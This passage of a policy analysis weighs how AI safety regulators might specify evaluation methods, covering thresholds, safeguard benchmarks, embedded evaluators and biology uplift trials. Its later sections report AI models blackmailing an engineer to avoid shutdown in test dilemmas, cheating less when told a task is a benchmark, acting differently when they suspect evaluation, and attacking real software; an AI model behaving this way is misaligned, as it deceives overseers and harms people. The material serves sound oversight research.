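Developers' safety frameworks usually set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs extra protection. GovAI recommends naming a response for each threshold. A framework might require, for example, that a model able to guide a novice through making a known pathogen have a specified level of protection against theft and misuse before release. Outsiders could then check whether the developer did what it promised.

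The thresholds have become somewhat similar. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that the lower biological thresholds at Anthropic and OpenAI both describe significant uplift to people with some technical expertise who want to make known weapons. But "significant" is too vague to establish which test results would count. Anthropic's policy has also become less specific. Earlier versions named the evaluations whose results would show that a model had passed a threshold, but version 3.2 does not.

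*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that serious evidence of risk could appear below a high threshold without prompting enough of a response. Anthropic did deploy protective measures for its model Mythos 5, even though it concluded that the model had not crossed the higher of the company's two thresholds. The post proposes intermediate levels linked to things a developer can measure, such as how long volunteers take to finish a task or how much human correction the model needs.

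A critic might answer that a rule may require a response that turns out to be wrong. *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, makes no claim about the ideal combination of safeguards because researchers are still working out how to measure their resistance to new kinds of attack. If a rule named a particular filter, developers might have to keep using it after attackers had learned to get around it.

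But a rule that specifies a response can require a level of protection and leave the technique open. For misuse, Schuett and colleagues suggested that standards bodies could set an objective, such as a certain robustness to jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards), and let developers decide how to reach it. That would be a narrower outcome duty inside the broad one, and it would still need a way to measure robustness.

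### A common standard for safeguards

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published in June 2026, addresses the lack of any agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, how they compare between models, or how they should strengthen as models become more capable. Its seven recommendations would standardize parts of this evaluation.

Developers would report how their safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, with separate results for each category of biological risk. They would also report how often a model refuses harmless requests. Without that number, a model that refused every question about biology would get a perfect safety score, although it would be useless to a medical researcher. A second set of results would cover how easily people can bypass the safeguards and what the model can do without them.

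Developers would also report on each major way they offer a model, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms or for different customers. They would specify how safeguards must become stronger as biological uplift rises, even within one capability tier, and report how they reassess those safeguards after new findings. GovAI's last two recommendations concern trusted-access programs, which give vetted researchers a model with fewer restrictions. Developers would introduce these programs as models become more scientifically capable, and add other oversight wherever they relax a restriction.

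GovAI says these recommendations are not a complete way to decide whether safeguards are adequate. Current evaluations mostly cover safeguards in the model itself and miss other defenses, such as controls on who gets access and monitoring after release. The report offers only a preliminary framework of questions that evaluators would need to answer about these other defenses. It also sketches "safeguard levels" that would combine the results into one rating against different kinds of attacker, but a regulator could not yet apply them.

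*BioTIER* (2026), which cites the June report, presents a shared benchmark that tests whether models refuse dangerous biological requests. A developer that reported its BioTIER score would satisfy part of the first recommendation. If every developer did so because the AI Office expected it, BioTIER would in practice become a required method, and GovAI's supporters would probably see that as progress.

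### Cheaper enforcement and a minimum standard

Schuett and colleagues also list cheaper enforcement among the benefits of specific rules. A recent example comes from management, which is easier to specify than virology. The EU's GPAI Code of Practice requires developers to allocate four kinds of responsibility for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2026) interprets that requirement, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and turns it into a detailed checklist. An official can go through a checklist much faster than they can assess an argument about what good management means.

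The savings depend on how many times officials can use a rule before it goes out of date. Suppose a compulsory biological test takes 20 staff-years to develop and validate, and saves half a staff-year on each model. The regulator breaks even after 40 models. If it assesses 15 models a year and has to replace the test after two years, it will have used the test on only 30 models, and the test will have taken more work than it saved. A reporting format that took 3 staff-years to write and saved the same amount of work per model would break even after six. The numbers are invented, but the example suggests why a regulator with few companies to supervise might standardize reports long before it standardizes tests.

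Checklists can also lead companies to satisfy the list and forget its purpose. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which programmed diesel cars to recognize official emissions tests and pollute less during them. Companies with poor incentives might exploit a vague principle or game a precise rule, so Schuett and colleagues think it is unclear whether such companies need more rules or fewer. One response is to use cheap standard checks to decide what to examine more closely. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's scientific service, recommends tiered evaluation, in which only some models undergo the more rigorous and costly tests.

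Supporters also want rules to set a minimum standard for careless developers, who can do very little testing under a vague duty and call it adequate. For instance, the Code calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, does not specify what that means in practice. A developer that gave evaluators two days with a heavily restricted model could argue that it had complied, but not if the rule set a minimum time and type of access.

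A minimum requirement can become the most that companies do, because a company that has met it has less reason to pay for more. Keeping the broad duty in force above the minimum helps, as in the Citigroup case, but only if developers believe the regulator would enforce that duty.

### Choosing a method before the science is ready

Specific rules are beneficial only if the methods they require work, and there are good reasons to doubt that anyone can yet choose such methods for dangerous capabilities. The JRC describes safety benchmarks for general-purpose models as still in development. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* calls itself a snapshot because the science is advancing so rapidly. Developers have an obvious interest in remaining free to choose their own methods, but the JRC's scientists, who work for the Commission, do not share that interest.

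Even a good test can give results that quickly go out of date. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores change from one day to the next, which it takes as evidence that developers keep modifying their safeguards. If a rule required one test before release, the result would describe the safeguards only as they were on the day of the test. Anthropic's decision to stop naming its decisive evaluations in advance may be another sign that tests go out of date quickly, although a company might also make that change because it wants more freedom.

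Supporters of more detail can answer that developers keep releasing models while regulators wait, and regulators have to judge those models on whatever evidence arrives. Standard reports would also speed up the science, because researchers could compare many results and learn which tests agree. Both GovAI reports rely heavily on reporting, and the October one leaves some of its recommendations to new guidance or a revised Code. GovAI is not neutral, since it belongs to the consortium developing biological evaluations for the AI Office, but its proposals are mostly milder than a compulsory test with a pass mark.

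That answer works less well for shared benchmarks than for reporting formats. Once every developer publishes a score on the same benchmark, a low score is embarrassing, and companies will work to raise it whether or not that makes anyone safer. A reporting duty can therefore push companies toward a particular test before the science supports it, even if no official intended that.

Nuclear power shows that rules can also become less specific. As Schuett and colleagues recount, American regulators began with detailed requirements for keeping the risk of a meltdown acceptable. Companies found these burdensome, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island helped show that the rules could not prevent major accidents. From the 1990s the regulator moved toward broader principles. An AI regulator that chose the wrong test might be able to correct it sooner, depending on how strong lock-in turns out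 to be. But it would start at a disadvantage, because AI regulators still know less than the companies they supervise. The early nuclear regulators knew more than the companies because the US military had developed the technology first.

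## The argument that the drift can be prevented

People who want to stop the drift argue that a regulator must judge evidence but need not specify it in advance. A law could name a method but accept substitutes. It could require a plan and let the developer decide what goes in it, or require the developer to defend its own choices. Experts could work inside the company and decide what to examine. These approaches would give developers more freedom than a compulsory test, at least until an official has to decide whether a particular developer has done enough.

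### Accepting substitutes

The simplest remedy is an equivalence clause. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) has two that work very differently.

One is in recital (f), part of the introductory text that guides how people read the commitments. Signatories recognize there that finding the most effective safety methods is still an "evolving challenge." Under the recital, if a developer can show that an alternative method is at least as safe and more efficient, that method should count as an advance in the state of the art and be considered for wider adoption. The recital sets no procedure for proposing an alternative and no deadline for an answer. Read literally, it also doesn't cover a method that is safer but more expensive.

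Rewarding a successful alternative could even restart the drift toward required methods. Signatories commit elsewhere in the Code to evaluations that are at least state of the art, so officials who recognize one developer's method as an advance might start to expect it from the others.

Measure 6.2, which covers security against theft and unauthorized access, is more definite. It relies on Appendix 4, which pairs each security objective with a listed measure. A developer can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, for example because its computer systems are unusual. Under Measure 7.3, it must also justify the alternative in its report to the AI Office, so the burden of proof is on the developer, but it knows from Appendix 4 which objective the alternative has to achieve.

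Such a clause suits encryption well. Suppose the objective is to stop someone who steals a disk from reading the model weights on it, and the listed measure is a particular cipher with a 256-bit key. A developer wants to use a different cipher with a key of the same length. A thief who tried every key would face about 10⁷⁷ possibilities with either cipher, so the official can concentrate on whether anyone has found a faster way to break the new one and how the company protects its keys. Cryptographers have published a great deal on both questions. The official also knows what kinds of attacker to consider, because Measure 6.1 requires developers to specify them. Measures for other security objectives can be harder to compare. For example, it would be harder to compare two programs for catching disloyal employees, since most companies catch very few.

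Replacing a biological-risk evaluation is harder still. A regulator might name an uplift study with 100 volunteers in each group, and a developer might want to use a cheaper automated test instead. If 40 percent of volunteers succeed with the model and 20 percent without it, the 20-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The automated test would therefore have to match a result that is quite uncertain.

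The developer might run both methods on ten older models and find that they agree on whether each one is dangerous. Ten agreements out of ten are still compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 26 percent, by the calculation behind the rule of three. Even if the two methods always agreed, that would show only that the automated test predicts the result of the uplift study, not that either one predicts an attack.

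The clause lets companies compete on encryption because engineers already agree on how to measure success. Officials would have to choose a measure for biological risk before they could judge two methods equal, and that choice would specify which evidence is acceptable, which the clause was supposed to avoid.

### Requiring a plan

A regulator could instead require developers to manage their risks and let them choose the method. Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue for this approach in *Regulating Multifunctionality* on the grounds that AI has many uses. They compare a general-purpose model to a Swiss army knife. Nobody can list in advance everything people will do with such a model, and its developers are often surprised. Models also differ in design, training and data, so an instruction that suits one may not suit another. Coglianese and Crum accept that some ways of building a model are better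 than others, but they think it is unrealistic to expect a regulator to specify the better ones.

Coglianese and Crum are nearly as doubtful about performance standards. In one of their examples, a restaurant uses a model to take orders and pass them to the kitchen, which seems harmless. The restaurant then lets the same model answer customers' questions about life-threatening allergies. A standard written for the first use would miss the main danger of the second. A regulator would have to foresee each problem, define an acceptable result and find a way to check whether it has been achieved. They concede that this check might be exceedingly difficult even if the regulator had foreseen and defined the problem.

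Coglianese and Crum prefer management duties because companies usually know more than regulators about how people use their products, what goes wrong and how to watch for it. The regulator's main task would be to make companies set demanding internal standards and meet them. They acknowledge that this works only if companies have the right incentives. They also think regulators of these models will need money, talent and good leadership even more than other regulators do.

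Their argument is most convincing against rules that try to cover everything a model might do. Duties about catastrophic risk are much narrower. An official worried about biological weapons can ignore restaurant orders and legal research and consider only how a model could help someone make or spread a pathogen. The variety of uses is therefore a weak reason to reject a compulsory virology test. A better reason is that it is hard to elicit different models' abilities with one procedure, though researchers might eventually solve that problem.

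A plan does not remove the need for a standard either. Under Measure 1.3 of the Code of Practice, developers must reassess their safety frameworks at least every twelve months, and sooner if they have reason to think something is wrong. The assessment covers whether the developer followed its framework (adherence) and whether the framework suits the risks (adequacy).

An official can check adherence by comparing what the developer did with what it promised, which requires no opinion about testing. But a developer that promised to ask its model ten easy questions, and then asked them, would pass. An official who objects that this is inadequate needs some idea of what would be adequate. If the official tells the developer to run an uplift study, and other developers hear about it, the study starts to become a required method.

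### Making the developer give reasons

Under a justification duty, the developer argues that its risk is acceptable and the regulator judges the argument. The Code of Practice already contains such duties. Measure 4.1 requires developers to define measurable levels of risk, based at least partly on what the model can do, and to justify how they use these levels to keep risk acceptable. They must also include a safety margin for problems such as poor elicitation or safeguards that attackers might bypass.

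Measure 7.2 requires a developer to give a detailed justification before release and to state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Those conditions could be very useful to an official. If the developer's argument depends on the model being unable to guide a novice through a certain laboratory procedure, a later test showing that it can should reopen the case.

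A safety case is the most fully developed version of this idea. The developer starts with a broad claim, such as that the model could not give dangerous help with a biological attack, and divides it into narrower claims that evidence can support. One developer might argue that its model lacks the necessary knowledge, and another might admit that its model has that knowledge but argue that its safeguards would stop an attacker. A regulator could accept both arguments, but a rule requiring a low score on a knowledge test would exclude the second developer.

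METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has reviewed an argument of this general kind. Anthropic concluded in an August 2026 report that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through the automation of AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A test with a single pass mark could not have expressed both judgments.

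METR's related work on the speed of Anthropic's research shows how much a result can depend on the choice of analysis. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main estimate from benchmark scores was that the company's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate. Alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. A regulator that required one of these calculations would have received one number and might never have seen the range. Without that requirement, it would have to decide how to respond to results ranging from almost no acceleration to nearly triple the earlier rate.

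In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doubts that there is enough evidence yet to judge the risk that humans lose control of AI. She thinks companies' claims about this risk are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring it. She wants outside investigators to spend their time producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can reach their own conclusions.

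Cotra expects that the industry will need shared technical standards with uniform enforcement, so she is not trying to keep the choice of method open forever. She objects to basing those standards on experts' private judgment. She favors publication partly because companies could learn about each other's safety practices in enough detail to replicate them. Published evidence makes a justification duty fairer, since outsiders can check the regulator's verdict, but it also makes copying easier.

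Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, tries to separate the duty to give reasons from any official view of the right answer. She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points in a model's life where a developer must make a judgment that better science would not settle. The developer would record its decision at each point and the principles behind it. The taxonomy could follow the Code's existing stages, from identifying risks to monitoring a model after release, and the Office could start with decisions already visible in public documents.

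One of Martino Lena's examples comes from OpenAI's published safety information on GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous task during a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 tasks, fails 20 and refuses 50. Its score is 80 percent if refusals count as successes, 30 percent if they count as failures, and 60 percent if the testers leave them out. She finds OpenAI's choice defensible, but objects that OpenAI did not distinguish it from a technical detail, so readers might not realize it was open to dispute.

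Her other examples are larger decisions. OpenAI reported that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor but released the model anyway, relying mainly on its alignment, meaning its disposition to act as its developer intends. Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to its model Mythos 5.1 before release, and a few days later committed to embedding outside evaluators. Martino Lena thinks the companies might have made either decision in good faith or for commercial reasons, and that regulators should not have to depend on luck.

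This proposal leaves the answer more open than the others do. The law would require a reporting format but no particular test, so a developer that counted refusals as failures could comply as fully as OpenAI, provided it explained why.

Some pressure would remain, because Martino Lena also wants the Office to compare developers, find the consistent outliers and challenge their choices. If four out of five developers counted refusals as successes, the fifth would expect questions, and its lawyers might advise it to change its scoring. Sometimes a developer would also give a poor reason for its choice, and the Office would have to decide whether to demand corrective measures. The taxonomy would give the Office better information for that decision, but it wouldn't provide a standard to apply.

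### Putting experts inside the company

A supervisor who works in a developer's office can choose what to examine after seeing what is there. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model miss too much. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, and the danger depends partly on how well the company monitors it. Apollo, which tests models for attempts to undermine human control, cites an incident in which OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose long before the final version, so testing that version could not have caught it.

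In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. The stated aim is to narrow the gap between what the company and its evaluators know about its systems. According to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. The report adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues, and compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station in the largest banks.

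OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 and named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's plan for METR to look for misbehavior in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. Within the agreed access, METR would set its own priorities and revise its searches as it went, which is almost the opposite of following a named test. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

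The agreements restrict what evaluators can publish. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the OpenAI agreements, and Mowshowitz quotes further terms from Apollo.

| Arrangement | Scale | What the evaluators cannot publish | What they can say about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people | Material in narrow preset categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and model architectures; Anthropic has no veto over the report as a whole | Whether they think a redaction was justified |
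| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Confidential information that OpenAI redacts, though not just because a finding is unfavorable; information from conversations with staff, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | How redactions and refusals to confirm affect the conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | Results about models that OpenAI uses only internally; intellectual property and other non-public information that OpenAI redacts | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and whether the restrictions affected the conclusions |

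OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She objects that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two assessors seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. Mowshowitz welcomes the program because nobody forced OpenAI to create it, but agrees that it falls short of Altman's promise.

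Secrecy is a bigger problem for a regulator that wants to rely on these experts. Between August and late October, METR studied Anthropic's research speed, and Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A British House of Commons committee then asked about the redactions. In a December 4 letter, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused to provide the full report because the omitted information could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

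A legislature that wanted to act on METR's finding would have to trust METR, whereas a skeptic can rerun a public test. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, thinks evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. But a test is repeatable only if its procedure is fixed, so demanding repeatable results pushes experts back toward named methods.

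Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with bank examiners altogether. He argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the industry, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. He wrote this in September, before Anthropic published its terms, but an agreement with a company still gives METR no legal powers, which government supervisors would have. According to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers.

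Embedded evaluation could itself become a required method. Anthropic and other companies have signed an accord at the White House pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it hopes to help establish best practices for the industry. METR, which now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, also provides technical assistance to the AI Office. If officials came to treat the absence of resident evaluators as a warning sign, a smaller developer might have to invite some even if it had a better way to show that its models were safe. The evaluators would still choose their own tests, so the law would in effect require a family of methods rather than a single one.

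### What it costs to keep the choice open

Equivalence clauses need the fewest staff. Officials only have to examine companies that depart from the list, and a company that follows the list can be fairly sure of complying. The expertise required depends on the subject. One good security engineer might settle a dispute about encryption in a week, but a claim that two biological evaluations are equivalent could take a research project to check.

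Under a management duty, ordinary auditors can check whether a company followed its plan, and companies can easily predict what paperwork they will need. Judging whether the plan is good enough takes specialists, whose verdicts are harder for companies to predict.

Judging arguments takes more staff time. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's study, which included about fifteen interviews, took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or roughly half a staff-year, to examine one question at one company. If a regulator did similar work on four risks at each of the twelve companies that had published frontier safety policies by late 2025, it would need about 25 staff-years per round. It would need fewer if it relied on the companies' documents, but it would then learn less about whether they were true.

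Permanent teams of six at the same twelve companies would take 72 people, nearly all of whom would need rare skills. Finding these people is probably harder than finding the money. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). But who pays still affects the evaluators' independence. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself thinks pooled or government funding would be better than paying Accenture directly. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

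Companies would find justification duties and resident experts the hardest to plan around, since both depend on the judgment of particular people. A developer that wants to release a model in June needs to know by January whether it will need an uplift study, because it would have to recruit volunteers. Officials could tell it early what evidence they expect. But if they asked for a study, rivals that learned of this would probably start recruiting volunteers too.

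## Whether tests can stand in for catastrophic outcomes

If tests tracked real risk well, a regulator would have little reason to require a particular method. The law could set an acceptable level of risk, and the regulator could accept any valid measurement of it. Police can enforce a speed limit with either radar or a laser because both measure the same speed. But if tests track risk poorly, two careful tests of the same model can support opposite decisions, and an official has to choose which test to rely on.

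Biological misuse is a useful case because researchers have tested one generation of models in several ways, ranging from quizzes to laboratory work.

### From a quiz score to an attack

The cheapest biological tests are sets of questions. A regulator who treats a high score as a sign of danger makes three inferences:

1. A model that answers well can also solve the problems that come up in laboratory work.
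2. A model that can solve those problems can get a novice through the work.
3. A novice with that help is more likely to carry out an attack.

Test questions don't measure the physical skill that laboratory work requires. Biologists rely on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and can't easily write down, such as how to keep a sample sterile or tell by eye whether cells are healthy. Test questions also supply the relevant facts, which someone working in a laboratory would have to notice on their own.

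Novices get less out of a model than experts do because they don't know the field. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that an expert can ask a precise question and catch a wrong answer, while a novice may not know what to ask next. Experts also write many of the test questions in technical language, so a high score may show only what a model can do for someone who already understands the subject.

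The largest gap in the inference is between a model helping a novice and an attack taking place. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and a place to work, and must complete every stage without attracting attention. The model's safeguards may hinder the attacker. Somebody also has to want to carry out an attack, and no test of a model can measure how many people do.

These gaps can make a model look either more or less dangerous than it is. A test would understate the danger, for example, if the tester spent an afternoon with one model and an attacker spent months working with several.

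### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested how much models help novices with physical laboratory work, in what they describe as the largest and longest randomized trial of its kind. It ran for eight weeks from June to August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, all had little or no relevant laboratory experience. The researchers assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone.

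Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked without technical instruction on five tasks that together modeled how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. The staff judging the results did not know which group had produced them. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, so the trial measured the models' help with less interference from safeguards.

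The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, but its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters, and with models more than doubling it.

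The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. At the internet group's actual success rate, Hong and colleagues had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard formula, they would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as they had, for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

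The group with models did better on less demanding measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent without them, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis they had not planned, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

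The records also suggest where some of the models' ability went unused. Models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Forty percent of the people with models never uploaded an image to one, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more were no better at growing cells.

The trial tested only a small part of what a novice with help would have to do to carry out an attack. The researchers provided the laboratory and supplies, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous project. They caution against concluding that participants could have set up a laboratory or completed such a project on their own.

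### One generation of models, four answers

A second study from February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. This time the models helped a great deal. They included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, all of which were also available in the laboratory trial.

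| What researchers measured | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Answers on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical troubleshooting questions | Leading model alone against expert virologists | The model beat 94 percent of the experts |
| Accuracy on eight sets of on-screen biology problems | Novices with models against novices with the internet | 4.16 times more accurate (2.63 to 6.87) |
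| Success at a typical laboratory task | Same comparison, pooled estimate | 1.42 times as likely (0.74 to 2.62) |
| Completion of the core laboratory sequence | Same comparison | 0.79 times as likely (0.24 to 2.62) |

The measured help from models shrinks as the task gets closer to real laboratory work. Part of the difference may come from the studies' designs. Only ten people did the written and multiple-choice problems in Zhang and colleagues' study, and participants know whether they are using a model. Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often beat novices who were using them, which is consistent with novices failing to use a model's full abilities.

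A regulator that accepted any valid measurement would have had trouble rejecting any of these four. A developer that wanted to release its model could have submitted the last one, and a critic could have cited the first. OpenAI's description of a trustworthy third-party evaluation includes checks on whether the model exploited a shortcut in the scoring or refused in ways that hid its ability. Such checks help establish that a quiz measured knowledge properly, but not how much that knowledge would help an attacker.

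An official who accepted only laboratory trials, because they are closest to the harm, would be choosing a family of methods and would still have to settle details such as how much virus counts as success. Hong and colleagues lowered that amount after the sessions had ended, but before learning which group anyone belonged to. If a law depended on the result, a developer and its critics could argue for months over a change like that.

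Laboratory trials are also slow. Participants finished in August 2025 and the results came out in February 2026, by which time developers had released newer models. MLex reported in *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had found by December 2025 that models far surpassed PhD-level experts in aspects of chemistry and biology, and today's models are stronger still. The low completion rates of 2025 are therefore poor evidence that a model released in December 2026 would give novices equally little help. Hong and colleagues also say their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

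Regulators could use occasional laboratory trials to learn what a quiz score indicates about laboratory performance, and then run the quiz on every new model. Researchers usually validate cheap tests this way. It would take far more data than now exists, because only nine people in the 2025 trial completed the core sequence.

### Training on cases like the test

A test can also stop predicting what it used to predict once developers start working to improve the score. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. The company had found that its models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first generated tens of thousands of similar dilemmas and trained a model on responses in which it behaved well.

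Training the model on cases like those in the test initially cut its rate of misbehavior on the test from 22 to 15 percent. Training on responses in which the model also reasoned about its values lowered the rate to about 3 percent, and a larger set of these responses lowered it to about 1 percent. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it.

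The researchers then trained another model on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. These conversations looked much less like the test than the earlier training data did, but they produced the same improvement with about one twenty-eighth as much text. This model also did better on an audit than the earlier one, a difference that a regulator who saw only the test scores would have missed.

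If a regulator named a test like this one, every developer would have a reason to train on similar cases, even without intending to cheat. A safety team that has to fix a failing score will collect examples of the failure and train the model to avoid them. The regulator might have chosen the test because it predicted behavior elsewhere, but the test could become less predictive as soon as the choice was public.

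Regulators could keep the test cases secret, replace them often, or require developers to disclose whether they trained on anything similar. Secrecy and frequent changes would make it harder for a company to know in advance whether it would pass, and that predictability is one of the main attractions of a specific rule. Disclosure would be less of a burden, but officials would need to decide how similar the training data can be to the test cases.

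Some tests should be more reliable. Kutasov and colleagues think it is sensible to train directly on test cases when the problem is narrow, such as a single known jailbreak, because fixing those cases fixes most of the problem. OpenAI built broader tests from real incidents involving a model that worked on tasks for long periods, and reports that improving the model's results on them led to safer behavior in actual use. OpenAI is assessing its own fix, but its tests plausibly worked better because they were drawn from real failures, which are closer to the conditions that matter than invented dilemmas are.

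The evidence from Anthropic is about how models tend to behave, and a test of dangerous knowledge could fail in a different way. The developer wants a low score on such a test, and training the model to refuse similar questions would lower the score without removing the knowledge.

### Models that recognize tests

Models now often recognize that they are in a test, as AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, in 96 percent of runs in one test a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

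A model can consider this and still behave as it otherwise would, so the 96 percent does not measure how often the test gave a false result. Anthropic's own figure comes closer to measuring that. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that a reviewer with tools for inspecting the model's internal workings looked for cases in which Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. The reviewer found such cases in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic does not estimate how much the behavior changed or whether it changed for the better.

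Safety tests can make models look worse than they are in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's objective had a large effect on its success rate, which shifted one way when the stated objective was correct and the other way when it was incorrect. A model that wrongly guesses a test's purpose may therefore fail for reasons that have little to do with real use.

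A small experiment on a newer model points the other way. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task it could cheat on. The model cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the pattern holds, tests of this kind could become less reliable with a new version of a model, even if the tests stay the same.

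Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence of a problem even when the model seems to think nothing is real. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people's software during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, and they reran the situation in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

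When a model can recognize tests, a failure may be more informative than a pass. This is awkward for a rule with a pass mark, because a company uses a pass to show that it has complied. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits, and explains where each falls short. A regulator that wanted the whole combination would have to require a program of work rather than a test.

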